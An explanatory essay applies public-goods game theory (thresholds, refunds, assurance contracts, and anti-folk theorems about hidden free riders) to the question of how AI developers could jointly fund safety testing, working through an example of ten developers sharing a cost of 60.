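# Sharing the cost of AI safety testing when free riders cannot be identified

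## Joint safety testing as a public good with a minimum cost

AI safety testing is the search for dangerous abilities and faults in an AI model, ideally before its release. Developers mostly test their own models or separately bring in outsiders to test them. In joint safety testing, several developers would pay together for tools, facilities or people that serve all of them. Economists study such arrangements as public goods, like street lighting and national defence, and the standard result is that people pay too little when they benefit whether or not they pay. Joint testing may also need a minimum budget before it is worth anything, and the developers may not know which of them would never contribute.

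### What developers could share

The simplest thing to share is a test suite, a set of tasks and questions with fixed rules for scoring a model's answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that AI companies fund common testing tools through MLCommons, an AI engineering body. Every evaluator could then use the same tools, which would make their results comparable. Under the proposal, however, only money from outside the industry should fund the standards that define "safe".

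A secure test facility is a larger undertaking. It is a computing environment where evaluators can study an unreleased model closely while the model and the company's secrets stay protected. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, argues in a call for research projects that independent scrutiny will need better technical infrastructure, because outside evaluators already struggle to get access to models and tighter security will make access harder.

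Developers could also share evaluators. The most thorough form of evaluators' work is what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Companies now arrange such work separately. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), each with its own assignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that companies pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators, because an evaluator that depends on one company's fees has a reason to be lenient with it.

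### Why firms that do not pay benefit too

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not pay for it. Economists define it by two properties, which *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (Prajapati, 2025) calls nonrivalry and nonexclusivity. Nonrivalry means that serving one more user costs nothing, and nonexclusivity means that nobody can keep a non-payer out. A good that is nonrival but can exclude non-payers, such as a toll bridge outside rush hour, is called a club good. In joint testing, a free rider is a developer that benefits from the programme without ever paying for it.

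Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examine the case for treating AI safety as a public good in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Test frameworks and safety protocols can spread widely without becoming less useful to those who already have them. A company may use intellectual property rights to keep a new technique to itself for a time, but AI researchers often publish openly, and the knowledge eventually shapes practice across the field. Competitors therefore benefit while whoever did the work bears the cost, and Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may supply too little safety. Even a firm that never read the test reports could benefit if the testing prevented an accident that would have turned the public against the whole industry.

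The same report identifies most of the argument's limits. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are scarce. An evaluator who spends a month on one company's model cannot spend that month on another's, so the evaluator's time is not a public good, even if the findings may be. Much safety work also makes models more capable, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep it private. Blomquist and colleagues consider protocols for assessing safety properties cleanly separable from capabilities research, but not evaluation methods that depend on sophisticated AI reasoning. They also worry that the "public good" label could backfire. Companies that expect to give their findings away have less reason to pay for the research, and leading developers may feel less responsible for safety if everybody shares the responsibility.

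OpenAI's agreements show that the benefits can be mixed in practice. Goodfire will publish its findings, but ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Evaluators can also share only what they can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages.

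The claim that testing is a public good is therefore strongest for published test suites and findings. The operators of a secure facility could exclude anyone who doesn't pay, so the facility becomes a public good only if they let everyone in or publish what they learn.

### The threshold and a worked example

Many public goods can be provided in any amount. Prajapati analyzes two roommates who each have ten hours a week to divide between cleaning and reading. When each chooses separately, they clean for two hours each, although both would be better off if each cleaned for three hours and twenty minutes. Free riding leaves the room dirtier than it should be, but they still benefit from the four hours of cleaning.

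A group gets a threshold public good only if total contributions, or the number of contributors, reaches a set minimum. How sharp that threshold is for joint safety testing depends on what the developers set out to buy. A secure test facility plausibly has a sharp one. With half the money, its builders might afford the computers but not the isolation and guarding that would persuade a company to bring in an unreleased model, and the facility is worth nothing if no company brings one. The threshold for a test suite is less sharp, since half as many tests would still catch some faults.

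Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers are considering a programme that costs 60 units a year and is worth 20 units a year to each of them. If the programme runs, the developers that joined split the cost equally. Each of them gets 20 minus its share of the cost, while a developer that did not join gets the full 20. If the programme does not run, every developer gets 0.

That last figure depends on the ten developers getting their money back if the group misses the threshold, so that in a failed attempt they lose the programme but no money. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) uses the same refund rule in its public goods game, but in the game of *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (2021), players lose their contributions. Without refunds, a developer that put 6 into a failed programme would end the year at minus 6, and fear of that outcome could be enough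 to stop it from paying.

| Developers that pay | Share of each | Net gain of a payer | Net gain of a non-payer | Net gain of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 140 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 140 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 140 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 | 140 |
| 10 | 6 | 14 | (none) | 140 |

The programme is worth running for the group because it brings total benefits of 200 at a cost of 60. Economists call an arrangement efficient if the programme runs whenever its total benefit exceeds its cost. Who pays does not affect efficiency, since the group gains 140 in every row of the table. Three payers could cover the cost without loss, each paying 20 for a benefit of 20. Two payers would each pay 30 and lose 10.

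A single developer that paid for everything would lose 40, which rules out the easiest solution. Some public goods have what Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call a privileged group, meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide the good whatever anyone else does. A developer that valued the programme at more than 60 could pay the whole bill and still come out ahead, but none of the ten values it that highly. They need each other to contribute, yet in every row that includes a non-payer, it does better than the payers by exactly the share it avoided.

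Each developer in the example is willing with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and is otherwise a free rider. A willing developer pays if doing so serves its own long-run interest and skips the payment otherwise. On average eight of the ten developers are willing, and the probability of fewer than three is below one in ten thousand, so there are almost certainly enough willing developers to cover the cost. However, each of them would prefer that the others pay.

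### Paying year after year

New models keep arriving, so the same developers must decide every year whether to help pay for testing. Economists call this a repeated game, in which each player can react to what the others did before. A developer that gains by not paying one year may lose later, when the others respond.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's gains and losses count relative to this period's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 now. A player with a discount factor near 1 is patient, while one with a discount factor near 0 cares mostly about the present.

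Two farmers who share an irrigation canal illustrate the free-rider problem. CORE Econ's *Repeated interaction*, part of an economics textbook, uses the same figures in an exercise with four farmers. Contributing to the canal's maintenance costs a farmer $10 a year and raises each farmer's crop income by $8. If both contribute, each receives $16, pays $10 and keeps $6. If only one contributes, the other gets $8 without paying anything. In a single year, a selfish farmer will not contribute, because contributing costs $10 and returns only $8 to that farmer, whatever the neighbour does.

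Suppose the farmers now meet every year, and each contributes until the other misses a payment, then stops for good. A farmer who skips a year collects $8 at once and nothing afterwards. A farmer who keeps paying collects $6 a year indefinitely, which is worth $6/(1 − δ) today, where the discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received next year. This is at least $8 whenever δ is at least 0.25, so farmers who value next year's dollar at 25 cents or more will keep paying, and neither will have to carry out the threat to stop.

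The folk theorem generalises this reasoning. Under the theorem, as summarised in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), a group of rational players of any size can cooperate if they are patient enough and know enough about each other's past behaviour. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) gives a more exact version for two players, citing Friedman (1971) and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986). If a pair of actions gives each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it, and the discount factor is large enough, the players can repeat that pair forever without either gaining by deviating.

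In the testing example, nine developers can hold the tenth to a payoff of 0 by refusing to pay. Every developer does better than that under an equal split among all ten, which leaves each with 14. The same is true if four developers always pay and the other six always ride free, which leaves each payer with 5. It is also stable for nobody to pay if nobody expects anyone else to. The folk theorem therefore shows that patient developers could fund the programme, but it does not predict whether they would. This is a known weakness of the theory. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) raises the complaint that with so many possible equilibria (outcomes from which no player gains by departing alone), repeated games lose much of their predictive power.

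### What the developers cannot see

The theorem also asks that the players know enough about each other, and developers could fall short of that in two quite different ways.

Suppose first that the developers see only the total raised. All ten have promised 6, and the account holds 54. Somebody did not pay, but the other developers cannot tell who, so they cannot respond to that developer in particular. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, because the players see only an imprecise signal of what happened instead of a full record. In principle, whoever keeps the account can solve this simply by publishing the list of payments.

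Suppose instead that the list is public and shows that one developer paid nothing. Nobody else can tell whether pressure would make it pay. It may be a free rider that will never pay, whatever the others threaten, or it may be a willing developer that skipped a payment because it expected the others to cover the bill. Pressure would work only on the willing developer. Game theorists call this kind of private information a player's type. Here, a developer's type is whether it is willing or a free rider, which only the developer itself knows.

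Publishing the accounts does not solve this problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky model some players as "commitment types" who always take the same action, and in their model these players cause trouble in large groups even when everyone observes every action. In a later paper, *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), they place the problem of a coarse overall signal and the problem of uncertainty about other players' types in separate strands of research.

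AI companies' public commitments are hard to interpret for the same reason, and staying out of one scheme is weak evidence of what a company would pay for in another. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a declaration in November 2026 that commits them to permit some independent testing of their models. Google and Meta did not sign. However, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google is planning a safety standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic.

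The farmers' rule also works poorly when types are hidden. Two willing farmers can safely threaten to stop for good after one missed payment. With ten developers, the chance that all are willing is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the same rule would end the programme in its first year about nine times out of ten. If the rule tolerated a few missed payments, the programme would survive the true free riders, but any willing developer could then skip payments and be mistaken for one.

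Views differ on whether the developers can overcome this problem. One is that if contributions only just reach the minimum, losing any one of them would stop the programme, so each contributor pays out of self-interest. Sceptics answer that in a large group, one more missing payment is hard to notice among those of the real free riders, so the willing stop paying too and voluntary funding collapses. Others would set a quota, running the programme only if a minimum number of developers join and dividing the cost among them, so that nobody needs to identify the free riders. A final view is that no voluntary scheme is reliable, and that somebody must either compel payment or withhold the benefits from those who do not pay.

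## The view that a threshold makes contributions enforce themselves

On this view, the developers need neither punishments nor a record of past payments, because a well-chosen minimum gives each a selfish reason to pay this year. The basic argument assumes that every developer is willing and that they all know this.

### Why each payer can be decisive

Suppose the ten developers agree that the testing programme will run only if all ten pay 6. A developer that expects the other nine to pay gains 14 if it pays too. If it refuses, the programme fails and it gains nothing. Economists call this developer "pivotal" because its choice determines whether the group reaches the threshold. The same is true of the other nine, so no developer can free ride.

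The two roommates who shared the cleaning had no such incentive, because each could clean a little less and still enjoy a fairly clean room. A decisive contributor is more like a customer in a shop, who can get the good only by paying for it, as Tabarrok (1998) observes in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed a version of this game in which each member contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and the group gets the good if enough members contribute. They found an equilibrium in which exactly the required number contribute, whether or not contributors get their money back after a failure. The required number can therefore be smaller than the group. If the programme needs six payments of 10, six developers can pay while four do not. Each of the six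 gains 10 and would gain nothing if it withdrew, because the programme would fail. The other four already gain 20 without paying.

In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) let people choose how much to give. In their example, a collector gathers money for a streetlight, buys it if the money covers the cost, and otherwise returns every contribution. Any contributions that add up to exactly the cost are an equilibrium, as long as nobody gives more than the light is worth to them, because anyone who gave less would lose the light and anyone who gave more would waste the difference. Bagnoli and Lipman concluded that voluntary contributions can pay for a public good efficiently, contrary to the standard economic intuition about free riding.

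### Which outcomes are stable

Under Bagnoli and Lipman's rules, the ten developers can split the 60 in any way that leaves no share above 20. They could each pay 6, or one could pay 15 and the other nine 5 each. At the extreme, three developers could pay 20 each while seven pay nothing. The programme runs in all of these equilibria, so they are all efficient.

As in the repeated game, nobody paying is also an equilibrium. Refunds create further equilibria in which the programme fails. If each developer pledges 4, the total is 40, and any one of them would have to raise its pledge to 24 to close the gap. None will do that, but none has a reason to withdraw its pledge either, since the money comes back. Pledges form an equilibrium of this kind whenever every group of nine developers pledges a total of 40 or less. Ten equal pledges of 4.4 meet that condition, even though they would cover almost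 three quarters of the cost. Pledges of 5 each are not an equilibrium, because any developer would gain by adding the missing 10.

Bagnoli and Lipman argue that these failures are fragile. They first rule out any pledge as large as the good's value to the player making it, because a smaller pledge never does worse and sometimes does better. They then require each player's choice to remain the best one even if the others occasionally make mistakes. Pledges are refunded if the programme fails, so a developer in a group stuck below the threshold needs to consider only the mistakes that would lead to success. If it pledges more, success takes fewer simultaneous mistakes by the others, and one mistake is far more likely than two at once. At least one developer therefore does better by pledging more, so only the equilibria that raise exactly 60 survive.

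In the simplest case, two people consider funding a streetlight that costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of them. Neither will give 0.6 or more, so the light can be built only if each gives more than 0.4. Giving nothing is therefore never better than giving, say, 0.5, and is sometimes worse.

This argument holds only if pledging takes no money or effort. Tabarrok points out that if it takes even a little, people who expect the others to refuse will refuse too, so pessimism becomes self-fulfilling. AI developers would at least have to pay lawyers to review the agreement, and a company that thought failure almost certain might not bother.

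### Developers that pay with some probability

Developers that cannot tell which equilibrium the others expect may behave unpredictably. Game theorists model this with a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random and each is indifferent between its options, given the probabilities with which the others choose theirs. Bolle (2014), in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, states the condition for indifference. When there are no refunds, it is

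benefit × chance of being decisive = share.

A payment changes the outcome only when it is decisive, so the left-hand side is the average gain from paying. Bolle traces the condition to the theory of voting, in which citizens weigh the effort of going to the polls against the small chance that their vote will decide the election.

If all ten developers must pay 6, a developer is decisive only when the other nine all pay. Let p be the probability that each developer pays. The condition is then 20p⁹ = 6, so p⁹ is 0.3 and p is about 0.875. A developer that pays gains 14 in three years out of ten and loses 6 in the other seven, so on average it gains nothing. Although all ten would benefit from the programme, it runs only when they all pay, which happens with probability p¹⁰, or about 26 percent of the time.

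If six of the ten developers must pay 10 each, a developer is decisive when exactly five of the other nine pay. If each pays with probability p, the chance of this is 126p⁵(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at about 0.26 when p is 5/9. Each developer's share is half its benefit, so it would be indifferent between paying and not paying only if its chance of being decisive were 0.5. There is therefore no mixed equilibrium in which all ten developers pay with the same probability.

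A mixed equilibrium is possible if the developers take different roles. Suppose four of them never pay and the other six each pay with probability 0.87. Those six are indifferent, the four do better by staying out, and the programme runs about 44 percent of the time. However, all ten would have to know which four were staying out, and every developer would rather be one of the four. A mixed equilibrium is also harder to sustain in larger groups, because the chance that exactly the right number of others pay tends to shrink. Palfrey and Rosenthal report that mixed equilibria "disappear" when the number of players becomes large.

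### Refunds and rebates

A refund returns contributions if the group misses the threshold, while a rebate rule determines what happens to the surplus if the group exceeds it. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) draws this distinction and illustrates it with a scheme that the Niagara Mohawk Power Company introduced in New York in 1995. Customers could add a fixed monthly fee to their electricity bills to pay for a green energy project. If too few joined, the company would return their money. If it collected too much, it could plant trees with the surplus.

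If the threshold requires all ten developers to pay 6, with refunds if it is missed, a payer ends up with 14 if the other nine pay and 0 otherwise, while a developer that refuses always gets 0. Paying is never worse, and it is strictly better if there is any chance that the other nine will pay. This eliminates the mixed equilibrium in which each developer pays with probability 0.875.

Refunds also have the perverse effect of creating more equilibria in which the programme fails. Without refunds, and setting aside random choices, the ten-payer rule has two equilibria: everyone pays or nobody does. With refunds, everyone paying is still an equilibrium, but so is any outcome in which two or more developers refuse, because no developer can make the programme run by changing its own choice and those that paid get their money back. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of the ten developers' choices,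 1,014 are equilibria, and the programme runs in only one of them. This fits Palfrey and Rosenthal's general finding that, when players do not randomise, every equilibrium without refunds is also an equilibrium with them, but not the reverse.

Marks and Croson compare three rebate rules. If ten developers each paid 7 towards a cost of 60, the organiser could discard the surplus of 10, return 1 to each developer, or spend the surplus on something similar, such as more tests. When contributors can choose any amount, all three rules have the same equilibria. Contributors in a successful equilibrium give exactly 60, so there is no surplus. Bagnoli and Lipman reach a similar conclusion for any rule under which giving one more dollar never raises the giver's rebate by more than a dollar.

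Rebates matter more when payments are fixed and developers choose at random, because more than six developers may pay. The following table shows the mixed equilibria in which all ten developers pay with the same probability. In the last row, the developers that pay divide the cost equally.

| Rule | Chance that each developer pays | Chance that the programme runs | Average gain of each developer |
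|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must pay 6, no refund | 0.875 | 26% | 0 |
| Six must pay 10, no refund or rebate | No such equilibrium | | |
| Six must pay 10, refund only | 0.49 | 36% | 4.9 |
| Six must pay 10, refund and rebate | 0.53 | 46% | 6.4 |

A rebate without a refund would not help the six-payer scheme. Even if all ten developers paid, each would still bear a cost of 6 after the rebate. A developer would therefore need at least a 0.3 chance of being decisive for paying to be worthwhile, but that chance cannot exceed 0.26.

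All of these gains are well below the 14 that each developer receives when all ten must pay and do. Bolle proves more generally that, when everyone in the group wants the project, players who choose at random under a lower threshold never expect to gain more than they would if the threshold required everyone to contribute and everyone did. This holds even if the additional contributions are pure waste, because failed attempts to free ride cost the group more than the waste does. The result favours the strictest threshold, but it compares a mixed equilibrium under the looser rule with the best equilibrium under the strict one. Without refunds, the strict rule also has an equilibrium in which nobody pays and a mixed one, shown in the table's first row, and the developers' average gain is zero in both.

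### Contracts that change the incentive to join

Tabarrok calls an ordinary promise to refund contributions an assurance contract, and proposes a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, to deal with pessimism. An organiser names a quota, a price and a failure payment. If enough people accept to meet the quota, each pays the price and the organiser provides the good. If too few accept, the organiser pays the failure payment to each person who did.

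Suppose an organiser offers the ten developers a quota of ten, a price of 6 and a failure payment of 1. A developer that accepts gets 14 if everyone else accepts and 1 if anyone refuses, while a developer that refuses gets 0 either way. Accepting is therefore better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. If all ten reason this way, the organiser never has to make the failure payments. Tabarrok compares this with a promise to repay a bank's depositors in full, which can prevent the bank run that would make the promise expensive. A lone organiser could charge each developer just under 20 and keep a profit of almost 140, but Tabarrok expects competition among organisers to push the price down to 6.

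The contract is weaker if its quota is below ten. With a quota of six and a price of 10, a developer that refuses gets 20 if six others accept, so accepting is no longer dominant. The programme still runs in every equilibrium in which the developers do not randomise, because a developer that expected failure would accept to collect the failure payment. However, the contract does not determine which of the 210 possible groups of six pays.

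*Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) adapts the idea to donors who choose how much to pledge. If the campaign fails, donors get their money back plus a bonus proportional to their pledge. With a bonus of 10 percent, the ten developers could no longer settle at a total of 40 or 44, because as long as the total stayed below 60, any of them could pledge slightly more and collect a larger bonus. In equilibrium, the pledges reach the threshold and the organiser pays no bonuses.

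However, somebody has to guarantee these payments. If one of the ten developers would never accept, a contract with a quota of ten would always fail and the organiser would owe the other nine. Tabarrok also studies a case where only each person knows how much they value the good. If those values are spread evenly between zero and one and the good costs nothing to provide, the organiser's most profitable contract with a large group succeeds only about half the time, even though providing the good would always be efficient.

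*Preplay Losing Contracts* replaces the reward with a penalty. Before the game, the players sign a contract that each will give up some of its own payoff if it fails to cooperate, and nobody else receives what it gives up. The paper's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing, although both would serve less time if neither confessed. Confessing saves a suspect at most five years in prison, so a contract that adds six years for confessing makes silence the better choice for both. In general, the penalty must exceed the most a player could gain by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

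If the testing programme gave no refunds, a developer could save at most 6 by skipping its payment, so a penalty of 7 would be enough to make it pay. The paper also proposes that the contract take effect only if everyone signs. A developer could then sign without the risk of being bound while others were not, and the paper concludes that signing is a dominant strategy. This conclusion needs qualifying, because if two other developers refuse to sign, the contract is void whatever the rest do, and signing brings them no benefit. Refusal by several developers is therefore still an equilibrium, as it is under a plain refund. Tabarrok's failure payment removes that equilibrium by making it worthwhile to accept even when others refuse.

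### What a threshold leaves unsettled

Even if the developers were sure to raise exactly 60, they would still have to agree on who pays what. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, describes threshold games as both a coordination problem and a bargaining problem. Players have to coordinate because contributing nothing is safe, while contributing is worthwhile only if enough others do the same. They have to bargain because each would like the others to carry more of the cost. A developer that expects the others to give in may hold out for a share of 2, and if several do this, the total falls short.

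Theory gives little basis for choosing among the splits. Economists often discard an equilibrium if another one would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, but that test cannot rank two ways of dividing the same bill. Bolle concludes that neither this criterion nor any other singles out one equilibrium. Equal shares of 6 are an obvious choice in the worked example because the ten developers are identical, but real AI developers differ greatly in size and in what they would gain from joint testing. If the programme were worth only 5 to one of the ten, that developer would refuse to pay 6, and an equal split would not be an equilibrium.

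The argument also depends on a sharp threshold. Bagnoli and Lipman consider two people who could buy one streetlight for 1 or two for 2.3. Each person values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7, so buying both is efficient. To raise 2.3, at least one of them must give more than 1. That person could give 1 less, lose only the second light and be 0.3 better off. A shared test suite is open to the same problem, because a developer that cut its payment would lose only some of the tests. Bagnoli and Lipman's remedy is to collect money in rounds, one for each additional light, and to stop at the first round that falls short. Each round then has a sharp threshold, although their proof that this works makes stronger assumptions about how carefully the players reason.

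Even if a threshold is sharp, developers may not know where it is when they make their pledges. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found that when the cost is uncertain, contributors often give too little in every equilibrium. For some probability distributions, even a very small amount of uncertainty causes this.

The worked example shows why. Suppose the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 70, and the developers learn it only after pledging. They get their pledges back if the programme fails, but no rebate of any surplus if it runs. If each pledged 7, they would cover even the highest cost. But a developer that cut its pledge by 1 would lower the chance of success by only five percentage points. It would come out ahead, losing 0.65 on average (5 percent of its gain of 13) and saving 0.95. In the only equilibrium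 that gives the programme any chance of running, each developer pledges about 6.4, and the programme runs about 68 percent of the time. It would be worth running every time, since even a cost of 70 is far below the total benefit of 200.

The strongest assumption is that the developers know how many of them will pay. Bagnoli and Lipman assume complete information throughout, which they call a very strong assumption. They show that their simplest result still holds with slight uncertainty about the players, but they expect greater uncertainty to reduce contributions, because people would weigh what they give against the chance that the good is provided anyway.

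A threshold can work without identifying the free riders if the developers know how many there are. If all ten know that exactly eight are willing, they can require eight payments of 7.5, and each willing developer is decisive if it expects the other seven to pay. But when each developer is willing with probability 0.8, exactly eight are willing only about 30 percent of the time. With fewer than eight, the programme fails even if every willing developer pays. With nine or ten, a willing developer can skip its payment and the programme may still run.

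## The view that hidden free riders defeat voluntary funding in large groups

Sceptics argue that any voluntary scheme fails in a large group because members are tempted to pass as free riders. Sugaya and Wolitzky stated this argument most precisely in 2020, for repeated games in which some players always take the same selfish action. Their result holds however patient the players are, even if every player sees every payment.

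### How a willing developer can copy a free rider

Suppose the ten developers have settled on a plan for the coming years. The plan can be as elaborate as they like, with thresholds, refunds, published accounts and boycotts, as long as it is an equilibrium.

Free riders ignore the plan and never pay. A willing developer can depart from the plan by copying them, paying nothing from the first year on. If three of the other nine developers are free riders, the group then sees four that never pay. It cannot tell the copier from a real free rider, so it responds as it would to four real ones. In general, when there are n free riders, a willing developer that copies them produces the same history as n + 1 real free riders would.

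Published accounts do not prevent this. The others could agree to stop the programme whenever a fourth non-payer appears. But they would then also have to stop it whenever four developers really are free riders, and would lose the programme themselves.

Using first-year payments to identify free riders gives willing developers a reason to hold back. If all eight willing developers pay in the first year and the group then divides the cost among those that paid for as long as the programme lasts, each owes 7.5 a year. If one holds back in the first year, it passes as a free rider from then on. The other seven pay about 8.6 each, and the one that held back gets 20 a year instead of 12.5. Under this rule, patience makes hiding more attractive, because the saving lasts as long as the programme does.

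Harsher threats fail for a different reason. In earlier models of cooperation among strangers, which Sugaya and Wolitzky build on, players who see anyone defect start defecting against everybody. The threat of this contagion can keep a group cooperating if all its members are rational, but a single player who always defects sets off the contagion anyway, as with the farmers' rule.

### Measuring how visible a copier is

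Anyone who copies the free riders adds one more non-payer, which may be enough to stop the programme. The size of that risk depends on how likely each possible number of free riders is.

Take one willing developer and let qₙ be the probability that n of the others are free riders. If the developer follows the plan, the group contains n developers that never pay with probability qₙ. If it copies, the whole distribution moves up by one, and the same number appears with probability qₙ₋₁. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the detectability of copying by the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event:

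Δ = the maximum, over all sets A of possible counts, of |Σ (qₙ − qₙ₋₁)|, summed over the n in A.

A value of 0 means that copying leaves no trace in the count, and a value of 1 means that the count always gives the copier away. In the worked example, each of the other nine developers is a free rider with probability 0.2, which gives these distributions:

| Developers that never pay | Probability if the developer follows the plan | Probability if it copies a free rider |
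|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 30.2% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| 5 or more | 2.0% | 8.6% |

The chance of seeing two or fewer non-payers is 73.8 percent if the developer follows the plan and 43.6 percent if it copies. No other set of counts produces a larger gap, so Δ is about 0.302. One developer's copying can therefore lower the chance that the programme runs by at most 30.2 percentage points, whatever rule the group uses to decide when it runs.

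When the probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, as they do here, Δ is the height of the peak. Copying is therefore hard to detect when no particular number of free riders is very likely. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of free riders "smooth" if Δ approaches zero as the group grows. This happens if each player independently has a fixed probability, between zero and one, of being a free rider.

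A few free riders are enough to hide a copier in a large group. If the average number of free riders stays at one while the group grows, Δ approaches about 0.37. If the average stays at some larger number m, Δ is roughly 1/√(2πm). This is about 0.13 when m is ten, so a copier would already be hard to notice in a group of a thousand players with an average of ten free riders.

### From detectability to a limit on cooperation

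Sugaya and Wolitzky next compare what willing players and free riders earn. In equilibrium, a willing player must earn at least as much as it would by copying. If it copied, it would earn what a free rider earns when the group contains one more free rider. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, shifting the count by one can lower the average payoff by no more than Δ. Therefore

average payoff of a willing player ≥ average payoff of a free rider − Δ.

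If Δ is small, free riders can be only slightly better off than willing players. Otherwise the willing would switch.

The next step uses the concept of a "pairwise dominant" action. An action is pairwise dominant if a player who takes it earns at least some fixed amount c more than a player who does not, whatever everybody else does. Not paying for the testing programme is pairwise dominant if there are no refunds, because in any year a non-payer ends up ahead of a payer by exactly the payer's share, whether or not the programme runs.

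A pairwise dominant action need not be a player's best choice, because pairwise dominance compares two players in the same year rather than two choices open to one player. In a year when the programme runs, the developers that paid are worse off than those that did not. But a decisive developer still gains by paying, because the programme would not run without its payment.

Each contribution therefore leaves a willing player at least c behind the free riders. Let γ be the fraction of the time that willing players contribute, with later periods discounted. The free riders' average lead is at least cγ and cannot exceed Δ, so γ is at most Δ/c. The published bound is slightly looser, at (1 + c)Δ/c, because some groups may contain no free riders to compare with. As Δ approaches zero, so does γ, which means willing players almost never contribute.

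A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how strong this can be. Players meet in random pairs each period without knowing whom they face. Two cooperators get 2/3 each, two defectors get 1/3 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Here c is slightly above 1/3. With 1,000 players, each a free rider with probability 0.2, Δ is about 0.032, so willing players cooperate at most 13 percent of the time in any equilibrium.

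The bound does not depend on the discount factor. A player who copies a free rider swaps one whole stream of payoffs for another, and the bound limits the difference between the two streams however much the player values the future. No amount of patience will therefore sustain cooperation, which is why the result is an "anti-folk theorem".

### The limit for ten developers

A more direct calculation gives a tighter limit for the testing programme. It follows a method that Sugaya and Wolitzky sketch for public goods in general.

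Let Yₙ be the fraction of years in which the programme runs when n of the ten developers are free riders. A willing developer that follows the plan gets 20 in each of those years, less its average payment t. If it copies a free rider, it pays nothing, but the programme runs only as often as it would with n + 1 free riders. Following the plan is worthwhile only if

t ≤ 20 × Σ qₙ(Yₙ − Yₙ₊₁) ≤ 20Δ ≈ 6.04.

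The sum in the middle is the chance that a willing developer is decisive, meaning that copying would stop the programme. The developer therefore pays, on average, no more than its benefit multiplied by that chance, which cannot exceed 0.302. This extends Bolle's single-year condition to any multi-year plan.

On average, eight of the ten developers are willing to contribute, so the group can raise at most about 48 a year. The programme costs 60, so voluntary payments could fund it in at most four years out of five, averaged over all the possible numbers of free riders.

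Assigning players different roles cannot overcome this limit. Appointing six payers in advance and excusing the other four, as in some of the equilibria of the threshold game, would not raise the average payoff. In their 2023 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that whenever players in a symmetric game have unequal roles, they can draw lots for those roles and get the same average payoffs while treating everyone alike. The calculation above then applies to the lottery.

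Refunds do not raise the limit of 6.04 either. Developers could pledge generously every year and have the money returned, but the limit applies only to money that the programme keeps. Refunds do change part of the argument, because not paying is no longer strictly pairwise dominant if payers get their money back in a failed year and end that year level with the non-payers.

Reaching the cap would also be difficult. If the programme ran every year regardless of how many developers paid, no payment would ever be decisive, the sum in the formula would be zero, and nobody would pay. To raise any money, the developers must let the programme fail for some numbers of free riders, even though it is always worth running, so no voluntary scheme of this kind can be efficient. However, 48 is a large part of 60, so for a group of ten the argument rules out a programme that runs every year but not one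 that runs in most years.

### Why a threshold escapes the limit on welfare

The 2020 theorem also limits how much the group can gain. Let U be the average payoff per player, U* the average if everybody took the selfish action, and z the probability that a player is a free rider. Let b be the largest change in the sum of everybody's payoffs that one player can cause by switching between the selfish action and another. Then, in every equilibrium,

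|U − U*| ≤ (1 − z) × b × (1 + c)/c × Δ.

In the prisoner's dilemma with random pairs, b is only 1/3, because a player's choice affects just that player and one partner. With 1,000 players, cooperation must therefore be so rare that the average payoff stays within about 0.034 of the 1/3 that everybody would get by always defecting.

A threshold breaks the link between the two. Suppose the programme needs eight payments of 7.5 and gives no refunds. The group loses 52.5 if only seven developers pay and gains 140 if eight do. On a scale where a developer's worst possible payoff is 0 and its best is 1, b is 7, about 21 times its value in the prisoner's dilemma. The formula's bound on how far the average payoff can differ from the selfish outcome is then nearly 8, which rules nothing out because the difference cannot exceed 1 on this scale.

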